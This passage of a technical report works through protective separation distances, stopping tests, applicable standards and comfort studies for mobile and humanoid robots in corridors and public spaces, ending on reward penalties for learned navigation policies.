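The allowances can be large. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through three cases for a fixed machine that takes 0.3 s to stop. In each case, the person's walking accounts for 0.48 m of the distance. If the sensor can detect objects 55 mm across, it will detect an upper arm, and the allowance for reaching is 0.39 m. Small additions for position error and object size bring the total to 0.97 m. If the sensor detects only objects of 70 mm or more, it can miss an arm completely, so the reaching allowance rises to 0.85 m and the total to 1.45 m. For a sensor that detects only objects of 200 mm or more, the total is 1.58 m.

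A scanner at ankle height does not detect an arm held out in front of the body. If the hazard includes a hand caught in a moving part, adding the allowances from the 70 mm case to the distance for the robot at 1 m/s gives 3.85 m. If a light knock on the hand is the worst that can happen, a risk assessment could justify a smaller distance. The current edition of ISO 13855 also lists supplements for vehicles, including one for brakes that weaken over time.

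Error in the robot's own position is usually a smaller problem for a mobile robot than for a fixed arm watched by sensors on the wall. A scanner mounted on the mobile robot measures the gap to the person directly, so an error in the robot's position on the map doesn't affect the measurement, though an error in how the scanner is mounted does.

### Where the reaction time goes

Yang and colleagues split reaction time into five parts: sensing, perception, inference, communication and actuation. Perception works out what the sensor data contain, and inference is the time the trained model takes to choose a command. The robot and the person keep moving during all five, so each extra second adds v_h + v_r to the distance. At 1 m/s, an extra 100 ms adds 0.26 m. Replacing a network that takes 0.1 s with one that takes 0.4 s therefore adds 0.78 m to the distance the robot needs.

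The worked example uses a faster robot controller and better brakes than those in the table above. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2.0 m/s². The three allowances add up to 0.33 m. The person covers 1.12 m before the robot stops, and the robot travels 0.20 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking, so the total distance needed is 1.90 m. An extra 100 ms of reaction time would add about 14% to this distance. These inputs are illustrative, and a real application needs measured ones.

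Large learned models can easily take more than 0.2 s. *Social Humanoid* (2026) reports a median delay of 308 ms over 200 measurements for a humanoid robot that responds to people, with optional steps that improve its movements left out. At 1 m/s, that delay alone would account for 0.80 m of separation. The delay includes fetching the camera image, estimating the person's pose and choosing a movement, but not the time the robot's legs need to respond.

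A median is also the wrong figure for a safety distance, since half of all responses take longer. *LACART* (2026), on collision avoidance for a robot car, makes the same point about averages. Its position data had a mean age of 62 ms, during which a robot at 1 m/s travels 6.2 cm, but the worst-case age could be much higher. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would exceed even its 99th-percentile response time once every ten seconds on average. An assessor should therefore ask for a justified upper limit, or for an independent function that stops the robot when an answer doesn't arrive in time.

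The calculation has to count time from the moment the sensor takes its measurement. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that checks that a corridor is clear, then enters after someone has stepped in. The check was correct when the robot made it but out of date by the time the robot moved.

### Which standard covers a robot among the public

The service-robot standard mentioned earlier is ISO 13482. In June 2026, ISO still listed its second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, and no notice of publication has followed. Anyone citing that edition in a contract should check its status first.

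ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft sent out for comment, has no requirements for service robots that travel in road traffic or carry people. A pavement robot that crosses streets therefore needs other rules for the crossing. The draft has clauses on collisions, braking, speed control and sensing objects. One annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance, but no annex covers separation distance.

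ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), known as ISO 10218-2, covers industrial robots once they are installed for a particular job. It has a binding annex on calculating separation distance and includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots working alongside people. But it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people allowed in are working adults, so it does not cover a hospital corridor with visitors and children.

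ISO 13855:2024 covers where to put safeguards around machinery and what speed to assume for people approaching it, but not whether a robot is suitable for the public. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, so it may suit a transport platform in a warehouse better than the same platform on a hospital ward. UL 3300, a North American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

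A developer can still use the industrial formula if they state this in the safety case and justify each input again for the people on site. An ISO working draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots notes that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. The developer therefore needs to reconsider inputs such as the 1.6 m/s walking speed.

### Why the formula fits corridors badly

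*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the same formula to the UR10e, a fixed robot arm made for work near people, and gets only 0.236 m before adding allowances for intrusion and the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm.

That result looks optimistic. The paper sets the arm's speed at 5 m/s, and an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 m. A reaction time of 4 ms also leaves no time to detect the person. But even 0.44 m is less than a sixth of the distance the corridor robot needs at 1 m/s, mainly because the arm stops much sooner.

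In a factory, engineers can usually leave a metre or two clear around an arm, or put up a fence. A corridor robot's protective separation distance moves with it. At 1 m/s, the robot would have to stop for anyone within 2.88 m, including a patient sitting by the wall. Slowing down only partly solves this, because as the robot's speed approaches zero, the formula still requires 0.48 m, the distance the person walks during the reaction time. In a narrow corridor, anyone beside the robot is closer than that.

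The version that Szabo and colleagues tested also didn't account for which way a person was moving. A robot stayed stopped while someone walked away from it, and started again only when the gap was large enough. This causes little delay in a work cell where people come and go, but a delivery robot following a slow walker down a corridor could spend most of the trip stopped.

Detecting people is also easier in a factory. The test system first recorded all the fixed objects in view, then treated anything new as a person, but a mobile robot's background changes constantly. People can also block a scanner's view of other people, and a wall hides everyone around a corner.

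The distance is harder to work out for walking humanoids, because their stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride when the stop command arrives. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and limits the robot's route and speed, but does not present the resulting distance as certified.

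Despite these problems, the formula works well along the length of a corridor, where the robot has room to see people coming and stop. There often isn't enough room beside the robot, so it has to stand still while people pass, or its developers have to show that contact would be harmless.

### Allowing contact below a force limit

Industrial rules offer a second method, power and force limiting. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that this method permits contact, which separation monitoring forbids, as long as the robot stays below a speed that depends on its mass and shape and on the force and pressure allowed on each part of the person's body.

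A simple model treats the body as a spring. When robot and person meet at relative speed v, the energy of the impact, ½μv², compresses a spring of stiffness k until the force reaches F = v·√(kμ). Rearranging gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k·μ), with μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here m_H is the moving mass of the person and m_R that of the robot. As an illustration, we use round numbers that don't come from a standard: a force limit of 250 N, a stiffness of 50,000 N/m and a person of 75 kg. The 48 kg W3 delivery robot could then make contact at up to 0.21 m/s, and a fully loaded MiR250, at 344 kg, at up to 0.14 m/s. The MiR250 is seven times as heavy, but its permitted speed is only about a third lower, because the person's own mass limits the force in a collision with something much heavier.

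Padding is more effective than cutting weight. If a soft bumper reduces the combined stiffness to a quarter, the permitted speed doubles. Contact area also matters, because a narrow edge can exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be harmless from a broad, rounded surface.

There are three reasons to be careful with this method in a corridor. The formula uses relative speed, so someone who walks into a stationary robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds the limit. It also describes a brief bump from which the body can recoil, but a robot can trap a person against a wall, and ISO 10218-2 lists separate limits for these two kinds of contact. Finally, the standard is written for working adults, so its limits may be too high for a small child or a frail patient.

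The robot's controller must also support the method. The humanoid in *Social Humanoid* has a low-level policy that neither senses nor adapts to contact forces, so the team relied on other precautions, including a dedicated operator who had to activate the robot's movements. Yang and colleagues treat the spring formula as only a first estimate, to be followed by contact tests on the actual robot.

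### The thresholds in learning research

Research on learned navigation mostly uses fixed distances, regardless of speed. Nishimura and Yonetani's reward uses 0.2 m, a common value in older work on crowd navigation, and Vaglio and colleagues use 0.5 m. Jafari and colleagues measure the share of the robot's path that lies within 1.2 m of a person.

With the assumed braking values, a robot moving at 0.40 m/s can stop within 0.2 m, which is enough if the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, 0.2 m isn't enough at any robot speed. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the person covers 0.48 m during the robot's reaction time, leaving only 2 cm. A threshold of 1.2 m is enough for robot speeds up to about 0.35 m/s, before allowances.

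The thresholds were meant to make robots less intrusive, and they can be useful for that. But they mislead a developer who takes "no intrusions" to mean that the robot can stop in time. Results are also hard to compare between papers. On the 1.2 m measure, Jafari and colleagues report 11% for their better method and 33% for an earlier learned policy, but the earlier study did not specify exactly which part of the path it counted.

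### What people accept

Three recent studies show why comfort needs a requirement of its own.

*CALM*, a 2027 CHI conference paper by Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, studied how close people let a robot come. Each of the 41 volunteers sat in a chair while a humanoid 1.18 m tall walked towards them at 0.4 m/s from 3.5 m away. They clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of what felt comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to stretched 45 cm forward, and each person tried all four in two rooms.

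With the arms down, the robot ended up 62 to 66 cm away on average, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. With the arms fully forward, it ended up 98 cm away in both rooms, which was 31 to 36 cm further. The arms added 45 cm, more than this increase, so people let the hands come about 10 cm closer than the body had. We can't tell from this whether they were watching the hands, the body or both.

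An average distance would leave about half of people uncomfortable, so the researchers also calculated the distance at which 80% would not yet have stopped the robot. It was 0.88 m with the arms down and 1.47 m with them fully forward. In a planning example, about 36% of people would stop a robot that had to come within 1.10 m with its arms out. If the robot paused at 1.47 m and lowered its arms before coming closer, about 8% would stop it. These distances apply once the robot has stopped, so it has to start braking before it reaches them.

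The narrower room, 2.5 m wide instead of 5 m, had no clear effect on where people stopped the robot. But 36 of the 41 volunteers said the robot's closeness made them feel more constrained in that room. Asking people to stop a robot therefore misses some of the discomfort that a questionnaire picks up. The volunteers were also 25 years old on average and held a stop button, which a patient in a waiting room doesn't have.

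In a hallway set-up like the one described earlier, Jafari and colleagues had 32 people rate each encounter with a wheeled robot out of five. In some trials, the robot was steered by one of two automatic methods. One reacted to distance, and the other reacted to both distance and the time left before a collision. In other trials, an operator drove the robot by remote control, although the volunteers believed it was always automatic.

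| Method | Mean smallest gap (m) | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, based on distance | 0.73 | 3 |
| Automatic, based on time to collision | 0.99 | 4 |
| Remote control at 1.4 m/s | 0.95 | 4 |
| Remote control at 2.8 m/s | 1.02 | 4 |

People were more comfortable with the automatic method that kept a larger gap, but distance doesn't fully explain their ratings. They rated the remote-controlled robot at 1.4 m/s slightly higher than that method, even though it drove faster near them and left about the same gap. They also found it smoother, which the researchers suggest was the reason. This seems likely, because a robot that wavers as it approaches is harder to predict, but the trials did not vary smoothness on its own.

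These gaps are all much smaller than the protective separation distance, which at 1.4 m/s, with the values used here, is 4.12 m before allowances. People were comfortable with less than 1 m, presumably relying on the robot to keep to its path, as they would with another pedestrian.

Shiba and colleagues tested timing as well as distance. In a mock apartment corridor 1.6 m wide, 42 company employees met the Toyota delivery robot driving at its normal 0.4 m/s. The robot kept going with short-range avoidance, stopped 1.2 m from the person, slowed down at that distance, or moved to the side of the corridor when the person was still 8 m away.

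Moving aside early did best, with people rating it 5.15 out of 7 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. It scored significantly higher than every alternative on safety and smoothness, and higher than all but stopping on politeness. It didn't get people to the end of the corridor any faster. In an earlier pilot with ten people, starting the move at 6 m felt too close and starting at 10 m confused some of them.

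The advantage disappeared at blind corners, where the robot couldn't detect people early enough to react at 8 m. Participants had no clear favourite among the behaviours there. Some wanted the robot to show that it had detected them, while others preferred it to keep moving normally.

### A requirement for the Toyota robot in its corridor

Yang and colleagues point out that a rule such as "the robot shall yield to pedestrians" can't be tested until someone turns it into a distance. The Toyota robot is a good example for working out that distance because the team designed it for one site, the apartment buildings of Woven City in Japan, and published its dimensions.

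With the assumed reaction time and braking rate, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s travels 0.20 m before it stops. In that time, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 m, for a total of 1.32 m. The stop at 1.2 m in the study would therefore come slightly too late.

The distance must also allow for error in the person's detected position. In the team's tests, the person detector had an average precision of 95.0% when a detection counted as correct within 0.3 m, and 98.8% within 0.5 m. Some detections were evidently off by more than 0.3 m, so 0.5 m is the safer allowance, although no allowance covers a person the detector misses completely. Adding 0.5 m brings the total to 1.82 m, and rounding up to 2.0 m leaves 0.18 m for mounting errors and swinging arms.

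It is harder for the robot and a person to pass each other. If the published wall distance of 0.45 m refers to the robot's centre line, a robot that has moved aside leaves a strip about 0.83 m wide. The designers allow 0.70 m for a walking person, so only 0.13 m remains between them. Under the formula, that gap is far too small if the robot is moving, but a person can walk past once it has stopped.

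A reasonable requirement would be:

1. The robot starts moving aside when an approaching person is 8 m away.
2. It starts braking no later than when anyone ahead or beside it comes within 2.0 m.
3. It stays still until that person is behind it.

The first rule comes from the comfort study and the other two from the stopping calculation. The robot should finish its sideways move in time, since the gap shrank by about 5 m during that move in the team's trials, which leaves about 3 m. The wait is short, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s passes the robot in about two seconds and someone walking half as fast in about four. Nobody has tested the three rules together on people, and some participants disliked a robot that stopped in front of them, so the combination needs its own comfort trial.

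An evaluator can then count a margin violation whenever the robot is still driving more than 0.7 s after a person ahead of or beside it comes within 2.0 m. The 0.7 s is the estimated time the robot needs to react and brake from 0.4 m/s, and it should be replaced once the actual time has been measured.

Apartment doors are the remaining problem. A resident can step out well inside 2.0 m, and the robot can't keep its distance because it can't see them beforehand. Moving aside also brings the robot to within about 13 cm of the wall where the doors are. On stretches with doors, it should therefore drive slowly enough for any contact to stay below the force limit, and the team has to confirm that speed with contact tests on the loaded robot.

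## Checking that the robot can stop as assumed

Most of the distances calculated so far depend on a reaction time of 0.3 s and a braking rate of 1.0 m/s². With those values, a robot moving at 1 m/s stops in 0.80 m, but needs 2.88 m if someone is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. A real robot may do better or worse, and its performance changes with the floor, the load and the person in front of it.

### Brakes, load and floor

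A robot needs more distance to stop on a downward slope because gravity pulls it forward. A 5% slope drops 5 cm for every metre travelled, so gravity accelerates the robot by about 0.49 m/s² (0.05 × 9.81). If the brakes can slow the robot at 1.0 m/s² on the level, they can slow it at only 0.51 m/s² on the way down. The robot still covers 0.30 m before it brakes, but braking now takes 1/(2 × 0.51) = 0.98 m, so it needs 1.28 m to stop instead of 0.80 m.

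The stop also takes longer, 2.26 s instead of 1.3 s, and an approaching person keeps walking during that time. The total distance needed rises from 2.88 m to 4.90 m, and about three quarters of the increase is the extra distance the person walks.

This calculation assumes that the brakes are already at their limit on level ground. Some robots brake gently only because their software limits braking, for example to keep a load from sliding. Such a robot may have enough force in reserve to brake just as well on a ramp, but finding out requires testing the robot on one.

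Extra load has a similar effect if the braking force stays the same. The MiR250 platform weighs 94 kg empty and 344 kg fully loaded. If its brakes had just enough force to slow the empty robot at 1.0 m/s², the loaded one would slow at 0.27 m/s² and need 2.13 m to stop from 1 m/s. Going down a 5% slope, it would not stop. A manufacturer presumably designs the brakes for the full load, but a hospital that hitches an unpowered cart to a commercial platform adds mass the manufacturer may not have allowed for.

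Wet floors mainly affect robots that brake hard. Even with every wheel braking, a robot can't slow down faster than μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor. Braking at 1.0 m/s² needs a coefficient of only about 0.10, so an indoor robot that brakes this gently has plenty of grip on most floors. Serve's pavement robots are designed to brake at about 0.5 g, which needs a coefficient of at least 0.5. If rain reduced the coefficient to 0.3, a robot braking from 4.9 m/s would need 5.6 m to stop instead of 3.9 m.

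The table shows the calculated effect of such changes on a robot moving at 1 m/s. The last column also accounts for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

| Change | Braking rate (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| One lost laser scan | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 3.27 |
| Brakes 20% weaker through wear | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 3.41 |
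| 5% downward slope | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 4.90 |
| Total mass doubled, same braking force | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 4.98 |
| Lost scan, worn brakes and slope together | 0.31 | 0.45 | 2.06 | 7.94 |

The separate effects of the lost scan, the worn brakes and the slope sum to about 0.76 m of extra stopping distance, but the three together add 1.26 m, because a given loss of braking lengthens the stop more when there is less braking left. A developer who tests worn brakes on level ground and new brakes on a ramp will therefore underestimate the stopping distance when both problems occur at once.

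### Late measurements

If a robot scans every 0.15 s and loses one scan, it drives for another 0.15 s before it can detect a person who has just appeared. A policy that compares its last three scans, as CALF does, doesn't have three scans of a new person until 0.30 s after the first. It may react before then, but with less information about how the person is moving.

A slow network or an overloaded processor also adds delay. A stop command sent by radio might be lost altogether, so the robot usually has a timer, known as a watchdog, that triggers a stop when messages fail to arrive. The stopping distance then has to allow for the full length of the timer, even if messages normally arrive much sooner.

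### People the sensors miss

An ankle-height scanner misses the shoe, so a robot that stops 0.30 m from the shin may already be touching the toe. Unless another sensor covers the floor, the simplest fix is to subtract 0.30 m from every measured distance to a person.

The scanner can also miss a leg between two beams. CALF uses readings from 216 directions, 1.67° apart. At 2.88 m, the distance needed at 1 m/s, neighbouring beams are 8.4 cm apart. A standard test cylinder for a human leg is 7 cm wide, so it could fit between them undetected until the robot moved a little.

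At ankle height, the scanner detects a wheelchair user as wheels, a frame and footrests instead of two legs that move in turn. The disc-trained policy of Vaglio and colleagues did badly with legs, so developers would need to test a policy trained only on pairs of legs separately with wheelchairs.

Test objects often represent an average adult. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British test procedure for farm robots, uses a standing dummy between 1.6 and 1.8 m tall on firm, dry ground. A robot could pass that test and still fail to detect a small child below its camera's view.

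At a blind corner, the robot has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With the assumed brakes and a person walking out at 1.6 m/s, it could drive at up to 0.48 m/s if people first come into view 1.5 m away. At 1.0 m, the limit falls to 0.26 m/s. If people first come into view less than 0.48 m away, no speed is low enough, because the person covers that distance before the robot reacts.

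The standards for driverless industrial vehicles allow for this limit. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) quotes proposed wording for an American safety standard that would require a vehicle to brake when a pedestrian steps out at the last instant, but says it "may not be expected to stop in time to prevent contact". The ASTM test therefore measures how much energy the vehicle loses before impact. If our robot is moving at 1 m/s and a person appears 0.5 m ahead and stands still, the robot brakes for only the last 0.2 m and hits them at 0.77 m/s, with 60% of its energy left. If they appear within 0.3 m, it hits them at full speed.

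The person's speed is another assumption to check. In the ARRNet procedure, a moving dummy crosses at no more than 1 m/s and enters the path 5 s before the robot arrives. A robot driving at 1 m/s is then still 5 m away, so the test provides little evidence that it can stop for someone who steps into its path late. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with pedestrians moving at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s, which leaves out brisk walkers and running children.

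### Measuring a stop

COVR, a European project on robots in shared spaces, publishes step-by-step safety tests, and the procedure below combines two of them. *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021) covers vehicles, but it was written for farm machines approaching a stationary person. *Maintain safe distance* covers industrial arms and excludes mobile platforms, but it has better instructions for triggering and recording a stop. The procedure also uses the half-speed runs and moving test piece from the ASTM method, and adds a few checks for service robots.

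1. Install the final software, switch on every safety function and let the robot warm up for an hour.
2. Load the robot to 110% of its rated capacity and secure the load. Test it empty as well, in case it stops worse that way.
3. Find the steepest and most slippery parts of the route, and test there in both wet and dry conditions. If several conditions can occur together, test them together.
4. Drive at half the intended top speed, at full speed and at 110% of it. If no safety function monitors the speed, also test at the fastest speed the robot can reach.
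5. Place a fixed object in the robot's path, first on the centre line and then at each edge of the detection zone. Then push a leg-sized cylinder into the path at several different points.
6. Record the robot's position and speed with instruments that don't depend on its own sensors.
7. Repeat every combination at least ten times.
8. Use the longest stopping distance and the longest stopping time in the separation formula, and add the measurement error.
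9. Lock the software and make the tested speed the robot's maximum. Repeat the tests after any change to the software, load, brakes, tyres or floor, and at set intervals to catch wear.

COVR requires a new validation after any modification to the robot's program. For a learned policy, new network weights count as a modification, so frequent retraining could become expensive.

Indoor wheeled robots also have their own test standard, ISO 18646-1. The British edition, BSI's *Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2016), has separate tests for stopping, the steepest slope a robot can handle and its top speed on a slope. These tests help a buyer compare products, but a hospital still needs to test the robot on the hospital's ramps.

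Hard braking can also tip a tall robot. If its centre of mass is 0.8 m above the floor and 0.2 m behind the front wheels, it starts to tip at a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s² on level ground, and at a lower one on a downward slope. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform for Dynamic Stability* (2020) checks for this with an inclinometer, which measures tilt.

The fixed object in step 5 shows how much room is left after a stop, but that gap depends on both how early the robot detects the object and how well it brakes. A robot with weak brakes may leave the same gap as one with strong brakes if it detects the object earlier. The moving cylinder separates the effects of detection and braking. In the ASTM method, a light sensor marks the moment the cylinder enters the robot's path, and a camera films the robot against a floor grid with 5 cm divisions. At 30 frames per second, a robot at 1 m/s moves 3.3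 cm between frames.

For robot arms, COVR recommends a more precise instrument, a wire that unwinds as the arm moves and is read at least 1,000 times a second. It should resolve a hundredth of the expected stopping distance, which is 8 mm for a stop of 0.80 m. It can also be used behind a mobile robot driving in a straight line. There it is better than counting wheel turns, because the count misses any distance the robot slides with its wheels locked.

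Testing at two speeds also shows which assumption is wrong. Dividing the stopping formula by speed gives

d/v = t + v/(2a)

so a graph of d/v against v is a straight line if the robot brakes evenly at the same rate at both speeds. Suppose a robot needs 0.275 m from 0.5 m/s and 0.80 m from 1 m/s. The values of d/v are 0.55 s and 0.80 s, which gives a reaction time of 0.30 s and a braking rate of 1.0 m/s². A higher line means that the reaction is slow, and a steeper one that the brakes are weak. A third speed shows whether the line is really straight.

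### How many runs, and which result to use

A single test run can be misleading. In an example from COVR's arm protocol, the sensor is 1.85 m from the point where the measurement starts. The first stop takes 0.49 s and requires a distance of at least 1.844 m, so the installation passes. The second takes 0.53 s and requires at least 1.898 m, so the installation fails. In the extra 0.04 s, an approaching person can walk another 6.4 cm.

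Ten runs are better, though they can't rule out rare failures. If a robot passes all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it passes five, the minimum in the ARRNet procedure, the rate could be as high as 45%. About 300 runs without a failure are needed to show that fewer than one stop in a hundred fails. That many runs is realistic for one or two critical conditions, such as the wettest ramp with the heaviest load, but not for every combination.

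As with reaction times, an average stopping distance isn't enough. Even the longest distance in ten runs has a 35% chance of being shorter than the 90th percentile, the distance that one stop in ten exceeds. A developer with only ten runs should add a margin to the longest distance. With several hundred runs, they could use a high percentile instead.

The mobile-platform protocol contains an error. Under its instructions, the tester compares the largest remaining gap with the limit, but the report form correctly uses the smallest. In the sample results, the robot stops 500, 490 and 520 mm from the object. Elsewhere in the protocol, COVR gives 0.5 m as an example clearance. The 490 mm run fails that limit, but a tester who checked only the largest gap would miss the failure.

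ARRNet's pass marks also need careful interpretation. It allows the robot up to 0.5 s to respond, counted only from detection. A robot moving at 1 m/s that took 0.4 s to detect someone and 0.5 s to respond would meet this limit, but it would travel 0.90 m before it began to brake. The required clearance is 300 mm, and a shoe can extend at least that far beyond the ankle. The most useful criterion for our purpose is that the robot must stop within 50 mm of the calculated point, because this tests the calculation directly.

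### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When its power goes off, a wheeled robot normally coasts or brakes to a stop and stays there. Standing still is therefore a convenient safe state for most robots, but not everywhere. A pavement robot that stops halfway across a road is still in danger and may block someone's way. Moving can also be the wrong choice, as with a driverless taxi in San Francisco described by Yang and colleagues. It misjudged a situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian.

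A walking humanoid stays upright because its controller keeps adjusting the motors, so cutting the power makes it fall. As it falls, it can hit someone roughly as far away as it is tall. It therefore needs power, working sensors and a working balance policy to stop safely and remain standing afterwards.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens feasibility study from August 2026, examined such a stop on a Unitree G1. The robot carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke its beams, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own balance policy brought it to a standing stop.

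The robot's stopping distance depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. A harsher stop isn't always safer, because it can push the robot further off balance than its balance policy can correct. A software update to that policy can also change the stopping distance.

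The study breaks the response into six parts:

| Part of the response | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Safety input reads the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39, with a limit of 192 |
| Robot's software receives the command | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

The team gives a worst case of about 1.1 s, which matches the longest times in the table only if the radio message takes 39 ms. If the message takes the full 192 ms that the watchdog allows, the total is 1.27 s. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.04 m, about 0.25 m more than with the shorter delay. The light curtain therefore has to be at least 2.04 m from the robot, before adding any allowance for reaching or for the robot's own movement.

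The researchers also cut the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 s. The longest time slightly exceeded even the corrected total. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging but still compatible with a fall in about one stop in five. The researchers left the full curve of stopping distance against speed, the rate of false alarms and the effect of lost radio messages to a later study.

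Nobody certified the humanoid's stopping system as a whole. For comparison, the paper uses a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which cuts power with two monitored switches and has a calculated dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 15,500 years of continuous use. The humanoid has no equivalent figure because nobody has established how often its balance policy fails, and its onboard computer isn't safety-rated. Engineers can use established methods to assess the external sensors and controller, but they can't yet do so for the part that keeps the robot upright.

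One proposed addition is a second network that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before that becomes impossible. This could prevent some falls, but the network's prediction is a probability and doesn't provide the missing failure rate.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

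ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under review by national bodies. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a German and European adoption project that began in March 2026. The draft covers two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs.

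The draft of ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. A humanoid that meets ISO 25785-1 in a factory would therefore need a separate safety case before working on a hospital ward.

### A simulator with perfect brakes

A policy can learn a stopping distance that is too short if the simulated robot brakes better than the real one. In the equations that Vaglio and colleagues give for LegNav, the simulated robot reaches its commanded speed instantly. It can go from 2 m/s to a standstill in one simulation step, with no braking distance or motor delay. But the paper plots commanded and applied speeds separately, so the software may contain a limit that the equations leave out.

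With the equations as published, the robot travels at most one 0.15 s step before it can respond to a person who has just appeared. It covers 0.15 m in that step at 1 m/s and 0.30 m at 2 m/s, while a real robot with our assumed values needs 0.80 m and 2.60 m to stop. Braking early has no safety benefit in such a simulator, and the reward is higher for arriving sooner. A policy could therefore learn to stay at 2 m/s until the gap is 0.30 m. A real robot following that policy would hit the person at full speed, because it travels 0.60 m before its brakes respond.

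The error is much smaller at low speed. At 0.3 m/s, the simulated robot travels up to 0.05 m before stopping and the real one 0.14 m. A successful trial on a small, slow robot such as the TurtleBot 4 therefore doesn't show that the same policy can stop a faster robot in time.

The first remedy is to put the measured delay and braking rate into the simulator. The second is domain randomisation, changing the simulator's values from run to run so that the policy has to work with all of them. If developers draw the reaction time uniformly between 0.2 and 0.5 s and the braking rate between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s², the stopping distance from 1 m/s ranges from 0.70 to 1.50 m. If the policy's inputs don't show which values apply, it has to leave enough room to stop under most of them.

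Randomisation protects the robot only against problems that occur often enough in training. The slowest sixth of reaction times coincides with the weakest tenth of braking rates in one run in 60. If late braking causes a collision only in those runs, CALF's 50-point penalty lowers the policy's average score by 0.83 points per run. Standing still for 42 steps, or about six seconds, loses the same number of points, so slowing down early is clearly worthwhile. If the combination occurs in one run in 10,000, the average loss is 0.005 points. That is less than the loss from waiting a single step, so training gives the policy almost no incentive to slow down early.

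A policy may need less of this caution if it can estimate how its own robot responds. Zhang and colleagues give their network its last three commands to reduce swerving. A network that could compare past commands with the robot's actual speed could in principle detect a slow motor or a weak brake. But it could detect poor braking only while braking, which might be too late on a wet ramp.

Recent experiments support randomisation in general, but they provide little evidence about brakes. The detector switching described earlier led the policy of Zhang and colleagues (2025) to leave more room. Vaglio and colleagues (2026) varied the speed limit in training, and their best policy rarely collided at any limit. They also added sensor noise by corrupting 6% of the laser beams, half to show empty space and half to show an obstacle at the robot itself. Neither result shows how much a policy gains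 from training with varied friction or motor delay. To measure that, a team would have to train one policy with fixed brakes and another with varied brakes, then test both on the same ramps and floors.

Before any such training, developers can check the simulator against the stopping tests by replaying each measured stop in simulation with the same speed, load and slope, then comparing the distances. ARRNet's tolerance of 50 mm is a reasonable target. If the simulated robot stops 0.3 m shorter than the real one, the developers should correct the simulated brakes before training the policy.

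## Training a policy that respects the distance

Once the simulated robot brakes like the real one, developers can train a policy to keep the distances worked out earlier. The mildest method subtracts points when the robot comes too close. Stronger methods cap the total amount of such violations or remove dangerous commands from the policy's choices.

### Penalties in the reward

A fixed-distance penalty does not depend on the robot's speed. *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical one as its baseline. The robot gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision, and loses up to 0.1 points per step when it is less than 0.2 m from the nearest person. At 0.1 m, it loses 0.05 points per step whether it is moving slowly or at top speed.

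Other rewards depend on speed. CALF's comfort penalty grows with the robot's speed. *SINRL* (2025) deducts points for any difference in speed between the robot and a nearby person, so the robot loses fewer points if it slows down near someone standing still. But if the comparison ignores direction, the robot loses no points under this rule when it and a person move straight toward each other, each at 1 m/s.

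The penalty that Maddumage and colleagues propose uses relative velocity, which covers both speed and direction. Each person has a penalty zone that stretches in the direction they are moving relative to the robot. With the published settings, it reaches a distance x from the person's centre, where

x = (R + 0.2)·(1 + v)^0.9

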